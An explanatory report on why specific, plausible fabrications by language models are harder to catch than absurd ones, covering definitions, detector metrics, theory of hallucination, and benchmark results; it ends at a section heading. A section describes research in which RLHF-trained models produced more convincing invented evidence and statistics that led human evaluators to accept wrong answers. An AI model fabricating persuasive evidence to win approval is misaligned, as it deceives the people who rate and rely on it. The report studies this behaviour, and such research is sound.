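# Why specific, plausible fabrications are harder to catch than absurd ones

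## What is a specific, plausible fabrication?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. This makes them fluent on almost any subject but does not make them accurate, and their false statements have the same tone as their correct ones. Most researchers call such errors "hallucinations". Some are easy to dismiss. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens with a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI Overview repeated, as fact, an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees that power computers. Others look like ordinary information, such as a court case with a proper citation or a lecture with a place and a date. These seem likely to be harder to catch, both for readers and for software that checks text, but testing that idea requires carefully defined terms.

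Three false sentences about John Lennon of the Beatles show the range:

- The Liverpool death: "John Lennon died in Liverpool."
- The Liverpool talk: "John Lennon spoke at the University of Liverpool on 14 March 1972."
- The Mona Lisa death: "John Lennon died in the Mona Lisa."

The claim that Lennon died in Liverpool names a real man and a real city but gets the connection between them wrong. He came from Liverpool, but he died in New York, where Mark David Chapman shot him on 8 December 1980. The Liverpool talk is also false, an example invented from real details. Lennon was not in Britain that spring. According to The Beatles Bible's *With Yoko Ono*, a biographical page on a reference site about the band, he left for New York in August 1971, "never to return". In March 1972 he was finishing the album *Some Time in New York City*, and until he got his green card in 1976, he risked losing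 the right to re-enter the United States if he travelled abroad. A reader can reject the Mona Lisa death without checking a biography, because nobody can die inside a painting.

A *fabrication* here is a false statement that a model presents as fact. It is *specific and plausible* if it has checkable details (names, places, dates) and fits what a reader already believes. An *absurd falsehood* is a false statement that a reader can reject from general knowledge alone. If a chatbot made these statements, the Liverpool talk would be a clear case of a specific, plausible fabrication and the Mona Lisa death a clear case of an absurd one. The Liverpool death falls between them. It has little detail, and anyone who remembers the shooting will reject it at once, but someone who knows only where the Beatles came from may accept it.

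### Four properties that vary separately

People discussing these errors tend to conflate four things: how specific a statement is, how plausible it is, whether its *entities* (named people, organisations, places, works or dates) are real, and how confident its wording is. Small edits to the Liverpool talk example show that each can change while the other three stay roughly the same.

| Property changed | Edited sentence |
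|---|---|
| Specificity | "John Lennon came back to England at least once after he moved to New York." |
| Plausibility | "John Lennon spoke at the University of Liverpool on 14 March 1872." |
| Real entities | "John Lennon spoke at the Wexcombe Institute in Liverpool on 14 March 1972." |
| Confidence | "John Lennon may have spoken at the University of Liverpool on 14 March 1972, but I am not sure." |

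Changing a single digit of the year makes the claim about the talk absurd, since Lennon was born in 1940, but the sentence stays just as specific. Few readers could tell that the Wexcombe Institute is an invented name. Using real names doesn't make a statement believable either, since every name in the Mona Lisa death example is real.

Plausibility is the hardest of the four to define because it depends on the reader. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) study scientific text that is fluent and wrong but sounds right to non-experts. One example is the claim that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration, which a biology student would reject but many other people would not. To build a test set, they took real answers from r/AskScience, a moderated science forum, and had a language model either reverse a claim or swap one term for another ("your DNA" became "your RNA").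 Human annotators then kept only the altered answers that were coherent, relevant and false. They kept a little under 60% of the final batch. Three annotators all checked a sample of 100, and pairs of them agreed about 73% of the time, so even people working from written guidelines often disagree about what counts as a convincing error.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, instead define plausibility as confidence. They reason that current models are fluent by default, so fluency no longer distinguishes one answer from another, whereas a flat assertion gives the reader no cue to check it. This definition suits their purpose of separating wrong answers from answers like "I don't know", but not this report's, because an unhedged claim that Lennon died in the Mona Lisa would count as plausible. Whether a confident tone makes a false statement more believable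 also needs testing. Shao suggests that fluency and an authoritative style could have this effect, but adds that the idea still lacks empirical support.

Few studies directly compare plausible falsehoods with absurd ones. Most vary a property that is related to plausibility but distinct from it, such as how close an error is to the truth, whether the model repeats it, or how familiar its subject is.

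### Invented entities, relational errors and non-events

Fabrications also differ in which part of the statement is false. The Wexcombe Institute is an *invented entity*. The Liverpool death is a *relational error*, a false link between real entities. The Liverpool talk is a *non-event*, something described as real that never happened.

Published classifications divide errors differently. Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, classify errors partly by the correction they need. An entity error can be corrected by changing one entity, while a relation error lies in a verb, preposition or adjective. An annotation guide in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) illustrates the entity error with "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin", which becomes true if Paris replaces Berlin. But many sentences can be corrected in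 more than one way. "John Lennon died in Liverpool" becomes true if New York replaces Liverpool or if "was born" replaces "died". The examples in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) have the same problem. Naming Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone counts as an entity error, because the right name is Alexander Graham Bell, but naming him as the inventor of the light bulb counts as a relation error, because he improved existing designs. Both statements have the same form, so the category depends only on which correction the annotator has in mind. "Relational error" is therefore used here to cover both entity and relation errors.

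A claim about an event that never happened can only be corrected by deleting it. Naming a different university would not make the sentence about 14 March 1972 true. Such a claim also does not fit the "invented" class of Mishra and colleagues, which requires an entity that does not exist. The nearest published category is probably "fictional attribution" in *HAD* (2025), which covers made-up information about real entities, such as quotations, that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove. The Liverpool talk does not quite fit this category either, because a biography disproves it. The same kind of sentence about a less well-documented person would fit, so the label depends partly on how much evidence survives.

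*FRED* (2025), which adapts the scheme of Mishra and colleagues to financial text, merges the "invented", "subjective" and "unverifiable" classes into one, arguing that they lack clear linguistic criteria. RAGTruth, a collection of labelled model errors, has the closest thing to a scale from absurd to plausible. According to *Mycelium* (2026), which compares many such schemes, RAGTruth divides both contradictions and unsupported additions into "evident" and "subtle". But those labels describe how an answer relates to a document the model was given, and a statement that subtly contradicts the document can still strike a reader as ridiculous.

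### The conflicting meanings of "confabulation"

Many papers on detection use the word "confabulation", a clinical term for the false stories that some patients use to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. In AI research it has at least three technical meanings.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines which of several likely words the model picks. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib under identical instructions sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The definition explicitly excludes errors that a model makes consistently because its training data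 contained them.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean something close to the opposite. They ask a model each question in its original form and then in many variants, using paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions, and different sampling settings. If the original answer is wrong and any variant brings out the right one, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If no variant does, but at least one draws an admission of uncertainty, they don't count the case as a hallucination. They call the error a confabulation if the model commits to a wrong answer under every condition. Trying one more paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

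*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) defines confabulation by where a reply falls in a space of texts. A program called a sentence encoder places each text in this space by converting it into a list of numbers, and texts with similar topic and wording lie close together. Marín posits a "plausibility region" around each question, which holds the replies that share vocabulary, names and sentence pattern with correct ones. A confabulation is a reply outside that region. If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, the reply is inside the region, near "Canberra", and Marín classifies the mistake separately as a factual error within the frame.

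Suppose, then, that someone asks a model where John Lennon died. The three definitions give different verdicts on each pattern of answers:

| The model's answers | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Marín |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Liverpool" on some runs, "New York" on others | confabulation | semantic illusion | error within the frame |
| "Liverpool" on every run and in every phrasing | excluded as a consistent error | confabulation | error within the frame |
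| "In the Mona Lisa" on every run and in every phrasing | excluded as a consistent error | confabulation | probably a confabulation |

Some sources use "confabulation" more loosely. Wang and colleagues use it for any fluent, plausible, incorrect scientific text, which would exclude the Mona Lisa example. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guidance document from the US standards agency, applies it to any false content that a system presents confidently, and also to answers that stray from the prompt or contradict the system's earlier statements. A finding about "confabulations" in one paper may therefore not apply to "confabulations" in another.

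For that reason, this report uses "fabrication" as the general term and other labels only where a particular paper uses them. A *self-consistent error* is a wrong answer that has the same meaning every time someone samples the model. As defined above, "fabrication" implies no intention, though NIST records the complaint that the word attributes human characteristics to software.

### How to score a detector

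A *detector* is any method that scores how likely a statement is to be false. Some detectors use the *hidden state* of the model that wrote the statement. The model processes each word through a series of layers, or stages of calculation, and the hidden state is the long list of numbers it computes for that word at each layer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property from the hidden state. To build a probe for truth, researchers collect a model's answers to questions with known solutions, record the hidden states, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a simple formula that predicts the mark from the numbers. Farquhar and colleagues trained such a probe on the final hidden state to compare with their own method. The point that Marín's encoder computes is different from a hidden state because the encoder is a separate program that needs only the finished text.

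Whatever its source, the output is usually a score, and a score has to sort false statements from true ones. Imagine a detector that rates six statements about Lennon, where a higher number means "more likely false":

| Statement | True or false | Score |
|---|---|---|
| He died in the Mona Lisa | false | 0.95 |
| He returned his MBE medal to the Queen | true | 0.60 |
| He died in Liverpool | false | 0.50 |
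| He married Yoko Ono in 1969 | true | 0.30 |
| He spoke at the University of Liverpool on 14 March 1972 | false | 0.20 |
| He moved to New York in 1971 | true | 0.10 |

Someone who uses this detector must choose a threshold. If it flags everything above 0.40, it catches two of the three false statements and wrongly flags one of the three true ones. Its *recall*, the share of errors it flags, is 2/3, and its *false positive rate*, the share of correct items it wrongly flags, is 1/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 also catches the Liverpool talk, raising recall to 3/3, but it wrongly flags the marriage too, doubling the false positive rate to 2/3.

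False alarms matter more than they may seem to, because true statements usually outnumber false ones. If 50 of 1,000 statements are false, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 40 of the false statements and 95 of the true ones.

*AUROC*, or AUC, measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random error gets a higher score than a random correct answer, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The table contains nine pairs of one false and one true statement. The Mona Lisa death scores higher than all three true statements, the Liverpool death higher than two and the Liverpool talk higher than one, so the AUROC is six out of nine, or about 0.67. But the detector scores 1.0 on the Mona Lisa death alone and 0.33, worse than guessing, on the Liverpool talk alone. A test set full of absurd errors could therefore make it look excellent.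 Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating recall separately for each type of error. Recall here is the probability that a method flags an answer, given that the answer is wrong and of that type.

### Software and people as catchers

The errors a detector can catch depend first on the information it has. Some tools have only the question, the answer and perhaps a source document. According to Marín, this is normal for a company that uses another firm's model over the internet. Such tools include classifiers that judge whether one passage follows from another, and language models asked to mark an answer. Wang and colleagues asked models whether an answer contained an error and, as a separate task, where the error was. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged 67% of single answers correctly, where guessing would give about 50%, but it located the swapped term in only 47% of cases.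 A tool can correctly judge an answer false without finding the mistake.

Other tools sample the model repeatedly or examine its hidden states. Sampling methods ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. The best known is *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues propose. It groups answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and rises as the answers spread over more meanings. According to Marín, such methods require 5 to 20 generated answers per question. Probes, which examine the hidden states, work without repeated sampling, but customers of commercial services generally cannot get access to those states.

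Readers, editors and fact-checkers can also catch fabrications. They usually have only the model's text, but they can compare it with what they remember or look something up. General knowledge is enough for them to reject the Mona Lisa death immediately, but to reject the Liverpool talk, they have to know or find out where Lennon was in March 1972.

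## Why do language models produce plausible errors rather than absurd ones?

A language model can write a fluent sentence about John Lennon's movements in March 1972 without any record of them. Training teaches it what such a sentence usually contains, and this pattern applies to far more people and dates than the facts it has learned.

### How a model fills a gap

During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model processes a huge collection of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next, and the training program adjusts it so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. Over billions of sentences the model picks up individual facts, but also patterns that many sentences share. Both affect how it completes a sentence that begins with a person's name and "was born in":

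1. In nearly every biography, a place or a date follows these words. Places and dates therefore get almost all the probability, whoever the person is, and "the Mona Lisa" gets almost none.
2. The context narrows the choice. If the text has mentioned an English rock band, English cities become more likely.
3. If the training text often gave this person's birthplace, the name itself raises the probability of the right city. If it did not, the probability stays spread over many cities that would suit such a person.
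4. The program picks one of the likely words and continues from there, in the same tone either way.

General patterns are enough to rule out the Mona Lisa as an answer, but choosing between Liverpool and Leeds requires the specific fact. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, was run outside its usual chat format, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The model lacked the specific fact because the name was unfamiliar, but the wording of the sentence was enough to narrow the answer to a sport.

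In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a similar example with a date. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Its three answers were "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All are real dates in the requested format, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the other two gave different titles that would also suit a researcher in his field. None gave the right title or year.

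### Why pretraining leaves errors behind

Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model will make some plausible errors even if its training text contains no mistakes. Their proof links generating statements to judging whether statements are valid. Any model that generates text can also be used as a judge, by checking whether it gives a statement a high or low probability. If it judges badly, it must also generate errors.

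The exact result needs a few definitions:

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- p(x) is the probability of a statement x in the training text, which contains only valid statements.
- q(x) is the probability that the *base model*, the model after pretraining alone, produces x. Its error rate is the total probability that q gives to E.
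- The judging test, called "Is-It-Valid", draws half its statements from the training text and half at random from E. The model accepts a statement if q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and otherwise rejects it. Its *misclassification rate* is the share of the test that it gets wrong.
- A is the set of all statements that the model accepts, and δ (delta) is the difference, ignoring the sign, between the total probabilities that q and p give to A.

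The bound is then:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof separately counts the errors that the model produces and accepts, and those that it produces but rejects. Because the test is half valid statements and half errors, twice the misclassification rate equals the share of errors that the model accepts plus the share of training text that it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces accepted errors at least as often as their share of E. The model produces rejected statements about as often as they occur in the training text, to within δ. The valid ones among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors. Adding the two groups of errors gives the bound.

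The term δ measures *miscalibration*, the gap between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies, and should be small after pretraining. If the accepted statements had too little total probability, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve the model's predictions of its training text, and a model flexible enough to make that change would learn it in training.

Birthdays make the bound concrete. Imagine 1,000 people whose birthdays the training text mentions equally often, with 364 wrong dates for each person. There are 364,000 possible errors and 1,001 valid statements, counting "I don't know", which never occurs in the training text. Four imaginary models would score as follows:

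| Model | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned no birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all dates | 1/2 | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Has learned half the birthdays and spreads the rest evenly | 1/4 | 0 | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Has learned every birthday | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 1/2 | 1 | none | 0% |

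The last model makes no errors, but it predicts its training text very poorly, so pretraining would not produce it. The bound also covers models that answer questions, with |V|/|E| replaced by the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

No pattern connects a person's name with a date of birth, so a language model can only learn each birthday from a text that states it. Kalai and colleagues estimate the share of birthdays a model will fail to learn with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads a random sample of birthday notices, and 20% of them concern a person who appears only once. Then the next notice has roughly a 20% chance of concerning someone who has not appeared at all. The number of facts that occur once therefore indicates how many facts the model never saw, but the facts that occur once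 aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

For facts without any pattern, the paper turns this estimate into a second bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, sr (the "singleton rate") is the number of questions answered exactly once in those examples, divided by N, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The paper's summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should err on at least 20% of them. This is approximately true, and only for very large training sets. The term with N lowers the bound by about 12 percentage points with a million examples and by about 0.5 with a billion.

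### The errors that remain are a selected group

A language model rarely produces a false statement if its probabilities clearly separate that statement from true ones. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of "Greatings. How kan eye help?", which breaks spelling patterns that any large model has learned, whereas a wrong birthday breaks no pattern. Training therefore removes most of the errors that the model can distinguish from facts, and the errors that remain are mainly those it separates badly. A detector that relies on the same patterns will have little evidence with which to identify them. Errors that a researcher creates by swapping words at random have not been filtered by training, so they may be easier to catch.

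Still, some errors that a model distinguishes poorly from correct answers are obvious to a reader. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7, though anyone who can spell the word can see there is only one. The likely cause is that models process text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word and counted correctly.

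The leading language models of the 1980s and 1990s made different errors from today's models because they predicted each word from only the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only "out of" to predict the next word, so it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" is correct. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must err at least half the time on this sentence and its counterpart with "He". As models improve, obvious errors disappear first, but only because the models learn the patterns that those errors break.

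The remaining errors may still be easy to catch by some methods. The imaginary model that has learned half the birthdays makes all its errors about the other half, where it gives each date the same tiny probability. Someone who reads only its text can't tell which dates are wrong, but someone who can see its probabilities could flag every statement with a low one. This would catch all the errors and wrongly flag only about 0.3% of the correct statements. The case is idealised, but it shows that the bound concerns how often errors occur, while how easily someone can catch them depends on what that person can see besides the text.

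The bound also cannot explain why absurd errors are rare, because V and E contain only plausible statements from the start. That explanation has to come from the patterns that models learn in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that the best current models rarely write nonsense, and that their theorem still holds if nonsense is included, though the error rate then combines nonsense with plausible errors. The theorem also applies only to well-calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that errors are inevitable, since a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would make none.

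Published criticism of the theory is mild so far. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, discusses the 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala on which this work builds. It describes the framework's assumptions that models generate text without a prompt and that every training statement is true as "significant simplifications", but adopts both. The 2025 theorem drops the first assumption and keeps the second. According to the 2025 paper, real training text, which contains mistakes, should lead to even more errors. *Innovation* also points out an oddity in the framework's definition of hallucination. A model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

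### How later training can favour convincing answers

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and answer questions well. This stage, called *post-training*, teaches the model to admit ignorance to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random then scores 1/365 of a point on average, while answering "I don't know" scores nothing, so developers who want high scores have a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

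The same grading favours specific answers. "In autumn" would be true of Kalai's birthday, but a grader that accepts only an exact date would mark it wrong, whereas "September 30" has a chance of being marked right. The paper proposes telling models the penalty for a mistake in advance. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and an error would lose t/(1−t) points, where t is a stated level of confidence. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, an error loses nine points, and a random guess at a birthday loses almost nine on average.

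Training on human ratings may also make a model's errors more plausible. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters who cannot check an answer may rate a wrong one highly because it looks right.

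Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one answering questions about long stories and one writing programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program. The researchers then compared how often people accepted wrong outputs before and after RLHF:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
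|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper calls these figures "false positive rates", but in this report's terms they are the shares of errors that evaluators missed. The models' accuracy barely improved, but their wrong arguments got better. Before RLHF, the question-answering model made up evidence that was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards its made-up evidence was more convincing and included invented statistics, and an evaluator cited one set of them as a reason for agreeing. This is close to directly observing training turn absurd fabrications into plausible ones.

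However, the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story. The model being trained was given only a small part of it, which lacked the answer in about 86–88% of cases. As a result, the model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They reran only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how far this experiment shows it happening in ordinary practice.

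Wen's team stands by its claim in a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The team argues that withholding the story imitates real raters, who have no time to check long documents. That defence is weak as an account of RLHF in general, since the team's paper did not mention the restriction, but it describes some situations well. A rater who reads that Lennon spoke in Liverpool on a certain day, and has no time to look it up, can reward only how convincing the claim sounds. The acceptance rates are therefore better evidence of how rewarding approval affects claims that raters cannot check than of the effects of RLHF as a whole.

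### When a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

Chatbots sometimes decline to answer, so something in the model must separate the questions it declines from those it answers. Part of this mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this part in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate program that breaks a hidden state down into many *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and a feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

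Researchers asked language models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four kinds of entity, some of the models' internal features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smallest model, a known-entity feature was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-entity feature was active on the invented title "Turquoise Submarine".

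To test whether these features affect the answers, the researchers changed them while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smallest model decline almost every time. Removing its effect from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The features also changed how strongly later parts of the model drew on the name when retrieving facts. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The changes the researchers made to the features were also large, about twice the size of the normal hidden state.

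In Claude 3.5 Haiku's chat format, features that promote a refusal are active by default, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. The features for familiar names respond to the name itself, so they can suppress a refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact requested. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined. When asked the same about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The features for familiar names were weakly active on his name, and suppressing them made the model decline instead. However, activating the features for unknown names was not enough to stop the model from answering a question about Michael Jordan, so this can be only part of the mechanism.

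The Karpathy answer is a relational error. A question about what John Lennon did on 14 March 1972 might go wrong in the same way, because his name is very familiar to the model but the fact about that day is missing. A question about the invented Wexcombe Institute would be more likely to trigger a refusal. If so, the mechanism blocks some of the easiest fabrications to expose and lets through those made from real names.

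Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of uncertainty in cases where a model answers anyway. In a small chat model, the best single feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. So there is some sign that the fact is missing before the answer begins, but it is too weak to prevent the error.

### Errors about obscure and invented things

If recognition works this way, models should make more errors about obscure real things than about invented ones. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short questions about artworks and research papers. Some were real but little known, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others were invented. Each field had 50 questions of each kind, written from the same templates, which asked for details such as an artwork's size or who wrote a paper. The models fabricated more often about the obscure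 real items and declined more often on the invented ones, with a pronounced gap in both fields. The researchers suggest that the training text contains a little about obscure items, enough to encourage a guess but not enough to get it right.

This experiment compared obscure subjects with invented ones, not plausible subjects with absurd ones. One of the invented papers, "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", would look real to most readers. The result therefore concerns what a model was trained on, and it supports the idea that fabrications cluster where a model has partial knowledge. Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. The reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 declined far more often than the ordinary version, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

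The main part of the benchmark measures how often models fabricate in long answers. It contains 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two further questions, and it instructs the models to cite sources. A claim fails if its source does not exist or does not match the citation, or if the source does not fully support it. For programming, a whole answer fails if it uses a package or function that does not exist. The average failure rates for some of the models were:

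| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8% | not tested |

These models came out between August and December 2025. Larger and newer models in the same family generally did better (GPT-5.2 had a rate of 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5), so the models of late 2026 probably have lower rates on the same questions. The rates also depend heavily on the test. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose hard subjects, and they note that GPT-5 family models had a rate of only about 1% on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics. Under their strict standard, a true claim also fails if the cited source does not support it. An automated judge made the decisions, and it agreed with human annotators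 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

On research questions without web search, 84.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed, but only 38.6% had a faulty reference. Roughly 45% of its claims therefore cited a real source that did not support them, an error that readers would miss if they checked only whether the source exists. Web search reduced faulty references to 7.0%, but about 23% of claims still cited a real source that did not support them. For GPT-5.2-thinking, search reduced faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of claims that cited a real source without support hardly changed, from about 47% to 46%.

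## Does closeness to the truth make a falsehood harder to detect from the text?

Training leaves language models with errors that resemble true statements, but these errors are not necessarily harder to catch. One way to test whether they are is to replace part of a fact with alternatives nearer to or further from the truth and see which versions a detector rejects. The detectors in this section use only text. Most are language models that judge a statement from what they learned in training. The others compare the wording of an answer with that of the question or a source.

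### Six false versions of one fact

Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest test of this kind in *KG-FPQ*. They started from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "John Lennon, place of death, New York City". They then replaced the object, for example with "Liverpool" or "the Mona Lisa", and kept the subject and relation the same.

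Each fact has six false versions, which differ in whether the graph links the replacement to the subject and in what the replacement has in common with the true answer. Liverpool is one step from Lennon because another fact connects them, and anything up to five steps away counted as linked. Liverpool is also a city, like the true answer, New York, while the Mona Lisa is a painting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turned the true facts into questions and a program swapped in the false objects, so the six questions about a fact differ only in the swapped name. The full set covers 14,860 facts about people, places and art (such as films and television series).

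Ten models answered questions like "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?" with only "yes" or "no". The correct answer was always "no", and on average they gave it this often:

| Replacement for the true answer | Art | People | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to the subject, same kind of thing (Liverpool) | 69.8% | 63.0% | 75.1% |
| Linked to the subject, different kind of thing | 82.9% | 75.1% | 86.2% |
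| Not linked, same kind of thing | 78.1% | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| Not linked, different kind of thing (the Mona Lisa) | 87.9% | 85.2% | 94.5% |
| Not linked, has the same relation to another subject | 73.8% | 81.0% | 89.5% |
| Not linked, has a different relation | 86.7% | 85.1% | 94.2% |

The models had more trouble detecting falsehoods that were closer to the truth. In art, they accepted about 30% of the closest falsehoods and 12% of distant ones like the Mona Lisa death. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, did much better overall but had a larger relative gap. It rejected 87.4% of the closest falsehoods in art and 98.8% of the distant ones, so it was about ten times as likely to accept a close one. For falsehoods about people, it rejected 78.3% of the closest and 98.8% of the distant ones.

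The researchers first asked each model about the true version, and asked about the false ones only if it said "yes". Without this check, a wrong answer about Liverpool might only mean that the model had never learned where Lennon died. The check did not always work, because some models favoured one answer whatever the question. Baichuan2-13B said "yes" to 90% of the true questions about art, and Llama 2 13B to only 19%, so a "yes" from Baichuan2-13B is weak evidence of what it has learned. But this bias affects all six versions alike, and all ten models did worse on the closest falsehoods than on the distant ones in all three subject areas.

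The check also makes the test unlike ordinary use. Models fabricate most when they lack the relevant fact, but in this test they usually had the fact that would expose the error. The results therefore show that a close falsehood can mislead a model that has the right answer, but not how the same model would judge a claim about something it never learned.

Distance in a graph is only a rough measure of plausibility. "John Lennon died in Yoko Ono" is absurd, but it joins two names that often occur together. For people, the models accepted about 25% of replacements that were of a different kind but linked in this way, compared with 15% of unlinked ones. Some of the effect therefore comes from association between names, whether or not the sentence makes sense. But some replacements of a "different kind" are believable. The graph sorts its entities into 794 concepts and treats directors and scientists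 as different kinds, so a false claim that someone married a director rather than a scientist would count as a distant edit. Comparing strictly plausible statements with strictly absurd ones might show a larger gap.

The gap was smaller when the models wrote freely. Zhu and colleagues also asked questions that assumed the falsehood, such as "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?", and counted an answer as correct if it rejected the premise. Eight open models rejected 48.0% of the closest falsehoods about art and 54.9% of the distant ones, a gap of 7 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the same models on yes-or-no questions. The gap was wider for falsehoods about people (47.6% and 65.3%) and places (54.5% and 67.8%).

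These models therefore went along with nearly half of the distant falsehoods in art, though they usually rejected the same claims when asked directly. Llama 3 8B, for example, rejected 95.9% of them in the yes-or-no test but only 66.4% when a question assumed them. Models often answer such questions without objecting even when they can detect the falsehood, so the yes-or-no scores are better evidence of what they can distinguish. Marking errors may also have blurred the gap, since the free-form answers were marked by another program, which agreed with human annotators 93% of the time.

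All ten models are now old. Later models could hardly improve on GPT-4's record with distant falsehoods, but they may now handle close ones just as well. There seems to be no direct replication on models from 2026. *IRB* (2026) also makes false-premise questions by altering entities and tests newer models such as GPT-5, but it reports scores in four settings that do not correspond to distance from the truth.

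This method also cannot produce claims about invented events, such as the Liverpool talk. It creates each false version by replacing one part of a true fact, and the claim about the talk has no true fact behind it. It is not obvious how to measure that claim's distance from the truth.

### Medical answers that had already fooled other models

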